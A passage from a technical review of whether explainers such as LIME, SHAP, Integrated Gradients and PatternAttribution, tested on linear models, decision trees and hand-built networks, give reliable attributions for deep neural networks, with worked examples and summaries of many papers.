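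Input-output explainers have trouble with some readable models too. Han and colleagues consider a model that adds up sine waves, one for each feature. If a feature's wave goes through a whole number of half-cycles between zero and the feature's value, the wave is zero at both ends. LIME and KernelSHAP give that feature no credit if they switch features off by setting them to zero, because the output stays the same. Yet a small change in the feature's value would change the output. In some experiments, explainers have done worse on additive models than on neural networks.

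### The microprocessor and the brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) relied on the same necessary-condition argument. It applied standard tools for analysing brains to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. The simulation covered all 3,510 transistors, and the "behaviours" were the start-up phases of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

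In one experiment, researchers removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher might conclude from the removals that some are Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some other transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

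Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are noisier and slower than transistors, have far more inputs and do much more in parallel, and they advise scepticism about generalising from chips to brains. But they note that brains also have interacting modules and oscillations, and they see little reason to expect the tools to work better on brains. This puts the burden of proof on the tools' defenders, but it doesn't show that the tools fail on brains. The choice of games may also have contributed to the tools' failure on the chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

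More damagingly, many results from the chip looked like results from real brains. They included weak correlations between pairs of transistors and regional "rhythms". Neuroscientists often treat such patterns as clues to how a brain computes, but on the chip they revealed little about the computation, so finding them in a brain is weaker evidence about how it computes than it seemed. A failure on a known system can therefore undermine a reason for trusting a method, even if the failure doesn't transfer to other systems. The same applies to explainers trusted mainly because their heat maps look sensible.

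### PatternAttribution in a deep network

PatternAttribution shows how little a pass can mean. Kindermans and colleagues derived it to be right on linear models. For each neuron it estimates a "pattern", the direction in which the input varies together with the neuron's output $y$:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

In the kitchen example the pattern is (1, 0), as long as heavier bowls don't tend to hold more flour. Multiplying the pattern by the weights and the output gives 500 and 0. For a deep network, the method estimates separate patterns for positive and negative outputs, to allow for the ReLU. It then passes the output score backwards through the layers, as in computing a gradient, but replaces the weights $w$ with $w\odot a_+$ (each weight times the matching entry of the positive pattern).

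Kindermans and colleagues tested their method not only on a linear model but also on VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They found that, for individual neurons, the learned patterns captured more of the information behind the neuron's output than the weights did. They also divided images into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those an explainer ranked highest. The network's confidence fell fastest when they followed PatternAttribution's ranking.

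*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) replaced the weights of the same kind of network with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The last layer makes the final choice between classes, so a faithful explanation should change when that layer's weights change. PatternAttribution's heat map only switched its sign. Several related methods also failed, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One version of LRP produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

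The reason is easiest to see in a rule that several of these methods share. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. For one layer this amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, so the heat map $r_0$ comes from a product of such matrices:

$$r_0=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,r_n$$

Here $r_n$ contains the score to be explained. Each column of the product shows how the relevance of one output ends up spread over the pixels. Take a tiny network with two pixels, two neurons in every layer, and the same matrix each time:

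$$Z^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

With one layer, the explanation for the first output, "cat", puts 70% of the relevance on the first pixel, and the explanation for "dog" puts 40% there. With two layers, the cat column becomes $0.7\times(0.7,\,0.3)+0.3\times(0.4,\,0.6)=(0.61,\,0.39)$, and the dog column becomes (0.52, 0.48). Each new column is a weighted average of the two original columns, so it lies between them. Each added layer averages the columns again, and in this example the gap between them shrinks to 30% of its previous size each time.

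| Number of layers | Share of the first pixel for "cat" | Share of the first pixel for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7000 | 0.4000 |
| 2 | 0.6100 | 0.5200 |
| 5 | 0.5725 | 0.5700 |
| 10 | 0.5714 | 0.5714 |

After ten layers the two explanations agree to four decimal places. Mathematicians say that a matrix has rank one when all its columns point in the same direction. It can then be written as $C=c\gamma^T$, and for any vector $v$,

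$$Cv=(\gamma^Tv)\,c$$

The upper layers determine $v$, but $v$ affects only the size and sign of the result, so the pattern of the heat map is always $c$. Researchers normally rescale heat maps before showing them, which removes the difference in size.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens for any convergent sequence of non-negative matrices, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. With negative entries, one column could be subtracted from another, giving a result outside the range between them. The theorem therefore does not apply to the ordinary gradient, which did not show the problem in their experiments. Of the methods they identified as having modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT avoided it. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and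 colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT showed the problem too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

PatternAttribution's convergence has been measured but not proved. When random vectors were fed into the top of the backward pass, the results at the bottom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Convergence was slower than under the positive-contribution rule but still exponential. The analysis of why it converges rests on a single set of learned patterns.

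A linear model could not have revealed this, because it has only one layer, so there is no product of matrices and there are no later layers to ignore. The neuron-by-neuron measurement on VGG-16 could not reveal it either, even though the network is deep, because it scored each step separately. The patch test involved the whole network. But as Sixt and colleagues point out, an ImageNet picture contains only one class of object, so a map that highlights the object can score well without depending on the class.

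The linear test of Kindermans and colleagues also misjudged other explainers on the question of convergence. Integrated Gradients failed the test but does not have the convergence problem.

Arras and colleagues claimed in 2022 that explanations from Deep Taylor Decomposition, the framework that PatternAttribution extends, do not suffer from these problems. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) tried to reproduce that work and took their reproducibility study as a sign of how hard it is to judge such explanations by experiment. They also found a gap in the theory, which expands each layer around a reference point that the user chooses. If the reference points stay constant near the input, the method reduces to something like gradient times input, but if they vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. A guarantee for one linear layer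 therefore places little constraint on what many layers produce together.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable reading, in which these heat maps show the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each input. Such a map could still be useful, but it would not be a feature attribution and would not explain why the network preferred "cat" to "dog".

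### Why explainers agree on linear models

Linear tests have another weakness, which concerns choosing between explainers. Han and colleagues proved that eight popular methods, including the four in the loan example, all solve versions of one problem:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is a linear model that approximates it around the input $x_0$, $\xi$ is a random change to that input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in $\ell$ and in the neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ from which $\xi$ is drawn. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and fit $g$ to the network's outputs, while the gradient methods fit $g$ to its slopes.

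The proof for the gradient methods uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from them. The best-matching linear model therefore has the network's average slope over the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, that average is the plain gradient. If the neighbourhood is the line from zero to the input, and the slope measures the effect of scaling the input up or down, the average is Integrated Gradients.

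A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the neighbourhood makes no difference and the eight methods give only two different answers. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies) and a variant of LIME called C-LIME return the weights. The other five return weight times value, if "off" means zero. For the loan applicant, the first group gives 2 and −3, and the second gives +10 and −12. A linear test can separate the two groups, which the algebra already does, but it cannot rank the methods within a group. The perfect scores of gradient methods on logistic regression in *OpenXAI* are also unsurprising, since the answer key there is the weights.

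On a network, the neighbourhood does affect which explanation method works best. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from national statistics. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, the methods that return weight times feature value on linear models did best. When they added a little random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

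They also proved that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear imitation of the network can achieve. Every linear imitation then has an error of at least $d$ at some point, and the explanation fails in any neighbourhood that includes that point. The proof needs no assumption about the form of the network, but for a linear model $d$ is zero, so the theorem does not rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere.

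The theorem is less worrying than it may sound, because the neighbourhood where the explanation is wrong can be far from any input the user cares about. A bank explaining an ordinary loan decision may not mind if the explanation is wrong for people who earn a billion dollars.

### When an attribution cannot show the direction of an effect

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, obtained a stronger result about behaviour close to the input. It covers every explainer that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness here allows the baseline output to be an average over many baseline inputs. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

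Suppose two networks score loan applicants on income alone. Both give 5 points to an applicant with an income of 5 and 2 points to an applicant with no income. Between incomes of 4 and 6, the first network's score rises by one point for each extra unit of income, while the second's falls by one point. If the baseline is the applicant with no income, completeness requires income's attribution to be 5 − 2 = +3 in both networks. The attribution therefore can't tell an applicant with an income of 5 whether earning slightly more would help, because it would raise the first network's score and lower the second's.

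The general proof works in the same way. It keeps the network's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the baseline average, and with it the attribution, has any desired value. This requires a baseline with some examples outside the neighbourhood of the input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that follow any chosen curve near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear curves. The theorem then states that for anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about a feature's local effect,

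$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of being right when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is the same probability when the other is true. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem's limit does not apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere, both near the applicant and near the baseline. The attribution is therefore $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, and dividing by $x_j-x'_j$ recovers the weight. SHAP and Integrated Gradients thus score perfectly on a linear test of recovering the local slope, which the theorem shows they cannot guarantee on networks.

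The theorem is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

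The test of direction was harder on SHAP and Integrated Gradients than it needed to be, because it predicted a rising output whenever the attribution was above some threshold. In the points system, income has a SHAP value of −2, but more income would still raise the score, so the test can mark correct SHAP values as wrong even on a linear model. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was the lowest value of each feature, which fits this explanation, because hardly any input is then below the baseline. Some of the poor results may therefore come from the rule used to turn attributions into predictions. The theorem doesn't have this problem, since it allows any such rule.

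A white-box test can reveal the weakness if the model is curved. For example, $f(x)=x^2-x$ has an output of 0 and a slope of +1 at $x=1$. If the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.75, the model's average output over the baseline is 0.75, so every complete explainer gives an attribution of −0.75. If the model is instead $ax^2-x$, with $a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put this error rate between 25% and 50% for models of this type. Their proposition as printed omits a necessary condition, such as a baseline that averages zero. A baseline fixed at 0.8 meets the printed conditions, but the error rate is then about 2%.

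Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user can still learn about the network's local behaviour by querying it many times near the input. For ten features and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of cases where the output is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

Later work disagrees about how much of the difficulty comes from complexity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing, in essence, that linear explanations can't capture complex models. It also shows that attributions fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear.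 Its analysis includes the Lasso, a linear model, as well as ensembles of trees. These failures come from correlation rather than depth, so they can carry over to networks, as with body mass index in the survey data.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single explanation reveals nothing definite about a complex model unless someone can confirm that the model's function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. A tester can check this directly on a white-box model, but checking it on an opaque network requires separate evidence, which a good score on the white-box model does not provide.

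## How does a network's computation differ from a decision path, and which differences matter?

A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and features that aren't checked along an input's path don't affect which leaf it reaches. In a deep network, each neuron in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the features, and every later layer combines the results again. A test on trees may therefore not reveal much about a deep network.

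How serious this doubt is depends on the explainer's access to the model. LIME and KernelSHAP use only inputs and outputs, so they would treat a tree and a network with identical outputs alike. They are affected only by the function the model computes, including its smoothness, the number of features, how strongly those features interact (an effect researchers have measured directly), and its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Explainers that use gradients or activations can also depend on how the network carries out the computation. A network's inner workings may therefore well be a reason to dismiss tree tests of explainers that rely on activations, but not tree tests of LIME.

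### Every ReLU network is a decision tree

In a formal sense, trees and networks are the same kind of model. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to rewrite any network as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. The argument is simplest for ReLU networks. A ReLU in effect multiplies a neuron's value by one or zero. With one hidden layer, the network is

$$f(x)=W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0x)=W_1A(x)W_0\,x$$

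Here $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the weights of the two layers, and $A(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. (A constant extra feature accounts for any biases.) All inputs that switch on the same neurons share the same $A$, so for them the network is a linear model with weights $W_1AW_0$. Checking whether each neuron's value is above zero determines which linear model applies. These checks are the splits of the tree, and the linear models are its leaves. In a deeper network, the results of one layer's checks also determine the weights in the next layer's checks.

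Suppose the bank's network has two hidden neurons, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{income}-\text{debts})$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{debts}-3)$, and its score is $2h_1-h_2$. The applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 4 has more income than debts, and debts above 3. These two conditions form a path to the leaf 2×income − 3×debts + 3, which gives a score of 1. The average applicant, with an income of 6 and debts of 2, also has more income than debts, but has debts below 3. This path leads to the leaf 2×income − 2×debts, which gives a score of 8.

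This tree gives a tester little help in deciding which explanation is correct. The usual method credits each split to the one feature it uses, but a split such as "is income greater than debts?" uses two features, and in a real network every split could use all of them. The leaves also contain linear models instead of single numbers, so the tester must again choose whether to credit features by their weights or by their weights times their values.

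The tree is also enormous, with up to $2^d$ leaves for a ReLU network with $d$ hidden neurons. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters already produces at least $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Some of these are impossible or redundant. He trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute $x^2$ from $x$, and its tree had 16 leaves. One path tested whether $x$ was below 0.32 after establishing that it was below −1.16. Removing such redundant tests left five leaves, and Aytekin could see from the uneven spacing of the thresholds that the network had not learned the curve's symmetry. But this network had only one input, so every test was a threshold on $x$. With many inputs, each test generally combines several of them. With smooth activation functions in place of ReLUs, an exact tree needs infinitely many branches.

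Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, converted networks into trees with far less time and memory by building only the branches that training data reach. One of their networks had 96 hidden neurons, so a complete tree could have had about $8\times10^{28}$ leaves. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

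Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, so they summarise each prediction by multiplying the weights in its leaf by the feature values. They call this product the ground truth for the network. It describes the leaf exactly, but for a ReLU network it is the gradient times the input, and like other ground truths of this type it depends on where each feature's zero is set. They warn that comparing explainers with this ground truth may favour one interpretation of "importance".

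Monke and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on each network and on its equivalent tree. In some classification tasks, the typical difference between the two explanations was more than twice the average size of an attribution. They conclude that these explainers depend on the implementation, and suggest that the sharp decision boundaries of classifiers may be responsible. But any sharp boundary is equally sharp in both models, and an explainer that only queries them should get the same outputs from both, so something else must have differed, possibly because of the pruning. If the tree lacks branches for inputs unlike the training data, the two models agree on real cases but may disagree on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. The researchers also point out that very small average attributions would inflate the relative error.

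Trees can also be encoded as networks. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* describes a 2024 method for encoding a tree as a ReLU network that always selects the same leaf as the tree and has exactly as many trainable weights. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches and leaves share parameters. Twenty neurons can therefore represent a tree with about a million leaves. An explainer that passes a test on a ten-leaf tree has passed on a function that can also be written as a ReLU network, but a very small and unusual one.

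### The same decisions from different scores

Even when a network and a tree make the same decisions, they may not compute the same scores. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, and a network usually gets from one level to another along a slope. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studied this difference for networks with a single hidden layer of unlimited width. He used a measure of complexity that corresponds to the smallest total weight such a network needs to represent a function. For a function of one variable that is flat at both ends, the measure is

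$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx$$

which adds up all the changes in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of $\varepsilon$ has a slope of $1/\varepsilon$. The slope changes by that amount at the bottom and again at the top, so the total is $2/\varepsilon$. This is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 2,000 for a width of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a tree's sudden step. Kumar proved that the complexity of a hard decision tree is infinite in any number of dimensions. Training that penalises large weights therefore pushes such a network away from an exact copy of the tree's output.

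The network can still copy every decision the tree makes. Kumar constructed a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches a fixed cut-off exactly where a tree with one box-shaped positive region outputs "yes". He warns that very different scores can produce the same classifier, so near-perfect accuracy can hide large differences between the scores.

The difference between a model's score and its decision matters because explainers usually explain the score. Suppose one bank gives applicants a score of 1 if their income is at least 5 and 0 otherwise, while another gives them a tenth of their income, and both approve anyone who scores at least 0.5. The two banks make the same decision about every applicant. But for an applicant with an income of 8, compared with the average of 6, income contributes nothing to the score at the first bank and +0.2 at the second, and both explanations are correct.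 LIME could find this difference without access to the models' internals. A tree that makes the same decisions as a network is therefore not necessarily a good stand-in for it when testing explainers.

### Two ways to compute "and"

The scores can also match on every input that could actually occur and still differ in between. Take the rule from the two-feature tree example, with $a=1$ for a steady income and $b=1$ for a clean repayment record. Two networks with a single neuron each can implement it:

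$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+2b-2)$$

Both networks give 1 for an applicant with both features and 0 for everyone else. Integrated Gradients explains an approval by moving along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), through points such as (0.8, 0.8) that describe no possible applicant. $f_1$ switches on halfway along this line and then has a slope of 1 for each feature, so the attributions are ½ and ½. The second network switches on two thirds of the way along, with slopes of 1 and 2, so its attributions are ⅓ and ⅔.

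| For the applicant with both features | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (0.8, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ⅓ and ⅔ |
| Shapley values, "off" means 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values, "off" means ½ | ½ and ½ | ¼ and ¾ |

With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are the same for both networks because their calculation uses only the four possible applicants. They can differ if a user instead represents a missing feature by its average, which is ½ when half of all applicants have each feature. The calculation then includes applicants with half a clean record, and the Shapley values for the second network are ¼ and ¾. So an input-output explainer can also be affected by a network's behaviour between the possible inputs, if it queries the network there.

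Integrated Gradients depends on the network's outputs at intermediate input values, but not on its internal wiring. Two networks that give the same output for every input, including impossible ones, have the same gradients and therefore the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and made it one of their axioms.

Some other internal-access explainers do depend on how a network implements its function. For inputs that are zero or positive, the networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ both compute $a+b$, so both output 2 at (1, 1). The rule that passes relevance backwards in proportion to positive contributions assigns 1 to each feature in the first network. In the second, it assigns all the relevance to the neuron that computes $2a+b$, and then passes 4/3 to $a$ and 2/3 to $b$.

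### Networks set by hand to find molecules

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) tested explainers on much larger examples of this kind. They built 14 graph neural networks, a type of network that chemists use for molecules, and set all the weights by hand. Each network detects one motif, a small arrangement of atoms and bonds. Atoms exchange messages along their bonds, and a message gets through only if the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond all have the right properties, so each layer works like a set of logic gates. The largest network has seven such layers.

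The researchers checked the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public database. For each motif, they used more than five million molecules that lacked it, including many chosen because they resembled it, and the networks made no errors. The ground truth for a molecule is the set of atoms that belong to any copy of the motif.

Each network comes in two versions that differ only in the final step, or readout. Let $p_i$ be a number that is positive only if atom $i$ completes the motif. The readouts are

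$$r_1=\max_i p_i,\qquad r_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_i\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_i)\Big)$$

Both mean "at least one atom completes the motif", but $r_1$ can be any size while $r_2$ never exceeds 1.

The group tested seven explainers. Saliency is the size of the gradient, and Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the input. Shapley Value Sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX were designed for graph networks. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen non-motif atom, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The first two columns of scores are averages over the 14 networks.

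| Explainer | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ | More conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.649 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.656 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.708 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.708 |

Changing the readout from $r_1$ to $r_2$ reduced the scores of both simple gradient methods from nearly perfect to the level of random guessing. When a molecule contains the motif, $r_2$ has levelled off at 1, so the computed gradient is zero for every atom. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this weakness with a single neuron. Integrated Gradients avoids it, and scored better with $r_2$ than with $r_1$ because the maximum in $r_1$ passes gradients to only one copy of the motif when a molecule has several.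 The scores of Shapley Value Sampling and SubgraphX, which rely on the network's outputs, hardly changed.

Shapley Value Sampling had a different problem, caused by the number of features. It ranked the atoms perfectly in all 100 molecules tested for one three-atom motif, but in only 3 of 22 for the largest motif. When an output requires many conditions at once, the condition added last in each sampled order gets all the credit. With 50 conditions and 100 random orders, each condition has a 13% chance of never coming last and so getting no credit. The researchers found that larger samples helped, especially with large motifs. A tree test with four features would not reveal this problem, even though the problem has nothing to do with depth or hidden layers.

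Integrated Gradients made mistakes in about 15% of the molecules with one particular motif. The motif includes a nitrogen atom, and one neuron checks whether that atom has at least four carbon neighbours. Integrated Gradients scales all the features up from zero by a factor $\alpha$, and each message is a product of three scaled quantities, so the neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$$

The signal switches on when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91, and strengthening any of the four carbons then strengthens it, even if one of them is outside the motif. Removing that outside carbon altogether would leave the network's answer unchanged, because a separate part of the network handles nitrogen atoms with three carbon neighbours. But in the example the researchers analysed, a carbon that is only partly present makes the output drop to zero. No real molecule has a partly present atom, but the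 attribution includes the network's behaviour on such inputs.

Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to make Integrated Gradients fail on purpose. Another of their motifs is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. The regular detector has one message-passing layer, and Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. The alternative has six layers, most of which only carry signals forward through a signal that nearly every atom emits. With the $r_2$ readout, it gives the same predictions as the regular detector for real molecules, but Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.60% of them, because credit spread to neighbouring atoms.

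The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the average AUROC was still 0.97, so the explanations usually scored a motif atom above an atom outside the motif. They could still show roughly where the motif was, but usually not exactly which atoms belonged to it.

PGExplainer is more directly sensitive to implementation because it scores each bond from the final activations of the atoms at its ends. In most of the 14 networks, nearly all atoms end with activations of zero, so PGExplainer cannot separate relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. The researchers built two further detectors for the same carbon-and-oxygen motif. PGExplainer was perfect on the one that left its final signal on the central carbon, but was perfect for only 5% of molecules on the one that moved the signal to that carbon's neighbours.

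The more conventional network in the table detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond, using a standard type of layer. No explainer did well on it. Saliency came first, although it had been no better than guessing with $r_2$, so the ranking of explainers changed from one white-box network to another. Part of the problem is that this network represents oxygen by a row of zeros, the same as a missing atom. Integrated Gradients uses zeros as its baseline, so it gives the oxygen no credit, but the answer key counts the oxygen as important because the network needs it to be there. Matuszek and colleagues think that Saliency credited the oxygen more or less by accident.

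*WOMBAT* advises against its use as a leaderboard. The paper claims to establish that a failure can happen and to help explain why, but it leaves open how often such failures occur in trained graph networks. Its networks multiply signals together in an unusual way, and its six-layer detector contains redundant steps that someone would add only to cause trouble. Training might produce something similar by chance, or it might do so only rarely.

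### Behaviour on unrealistic inputs

Many of the altered cases that LIME and SHAP send to a model resemble nothing in the data, and partly present atoms are an extreme example. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's behaviour on such cases can determine the explanation. Using data on criminal justice, crime rates and credit, they built classifiers that decided real cases entirely by race or gender but behaved differently on altered ones. LIME and SHAP often ranked harmless features as the most important for these classifiers.

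The classifiers were designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models mislead explainers. None of the classifiers was a deep network. The weakness comes from the difference between real and altered inputs, and a tester can study it with quite simple models.

An ordinary tree and an ordinary network can behave very differently in that gap, though. Aytekin's network learned $x^2$ from values of $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5, and above 1 its output is $3.47x-2.83$. At $x=10$ it returns about 32, although no output in training was above 6.25. A regression tree trained on the same data would return the average of a group of training outcomes, so its output could never exceed 6.25. An explainer that queries points far outside the data might get moderate outputs from the tree and extreme ones from the network. A good score on the tree would then be little evidence of how well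 the explainer handles extreme outputs. The problem shrinks if the explainer stays close to realistic inputs, or if the tester chooses a white-box model that extrapolates as the network does.

### One behaviour, many mechanisms

A feature attribution leaves out the steps between input and output. Some researchers want those steps too, and look for the algorithm that a network carries out. The steps are easy to find for a tree, because the decision path lists the tests applied to the input. A small network's weights, whether set by hand or trained, give an equally complete record of its arithmetic, but turning that record into a simple algorithm is harder.

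Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether current methods give a unique explanation of a network's computation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections that do the job on their own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with their activations, giving more than 45,000 accounts of how the network computes XOR.

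They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit-based accounts rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

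Some of this variety may be harmless, because two circuits count as different if one includes a connection that the other lacks, and two accounts count as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A tester could prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting an entirely different account.

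The finding makes it harder to write an answer key for explainers that describe mechanisms. If the key lists one circuit and the explainer finds another that works equally well, a low score would be unfair. The same problem arises with a decision tree when the key gives credit for the feature that happened to be tested first.

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys and that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. Their one larger example is a network that separates handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 neurons followed by much narrower layers, and its narrow final part alone contains 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with the entire earlier part, so the full network has at least as many.

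## Do explainers rank the same on white-box models and on neural networks?

A developer who uses simple models to choose an explainer for a network needs the explainers to rank the same on both. To check this, researchers need to score the same explainers on both kinds of model, preferably against ground truth each time. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) does this with networks that have an unusually simple structure. Most other comparisons replace ground truth for the network with a proxy, such as how much its output changes when the tester alters the top-ranked features, and the proxy may not rank explainers by accuracy.

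### Additive models on both sides

The models in Carmichael and Scheirer's study all add up separate effects:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j}f_j(x_{D_j})=\sum_j C_j$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of features that effect $j$ uses, and $C_j$, the ground truth, is the amount the effect adds to the output for one input. In a generalized additive model (GAM), each effect is a smooth curve or surface fitted to the data. In the additive networks, each effect is a small three-layer neural network. On each dataset, the effects in the GAM and the network used the same sets of features.

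An effect can involve several features, but the explainers give one number per feature. Suppose the bank's model has a joint effect for income and debts and a separate one for age. A procedure called MatchEffects adds the explainer's numbers for income and debts and compares the total with the joint effect. This avoids the problem with decision trees, where the key splits credit for an interaction based on which feature the tree happened to test first.

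But if the model also has a joint effect for debts and age, all three features end up in one group, and only their total can be compared. An explanation could then pass by adding up to the output, even if it divided the credit among the features badly. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that most deep networks would make their test uninformative for this reason, so the networks they used had to be additive.

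The five explainers tested were LIME, KernelSHAP, PDP, MAPLE and SHAPR. PDP (partial dependence plot) holds one feature at its actual value and averages the model's output over the data. MAPLE fits a linear model to training cases that a random forest treats as similar to the input. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features.

The first experiment used 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features, interactions and features per interaction. SHAP did best overall. LIME did better than MAPLE on one measure of distance and worse on the other.

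Those averages don't cover the same formulas, though. SHAP explained 91% of them and LIME only 39%, partly because some altered inputs were invalid, for example when a formula took the logarithm of a negative number. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew, because among the larger formulas it succeeded only on the simpler ones.

### SHAP stays first and the others change places

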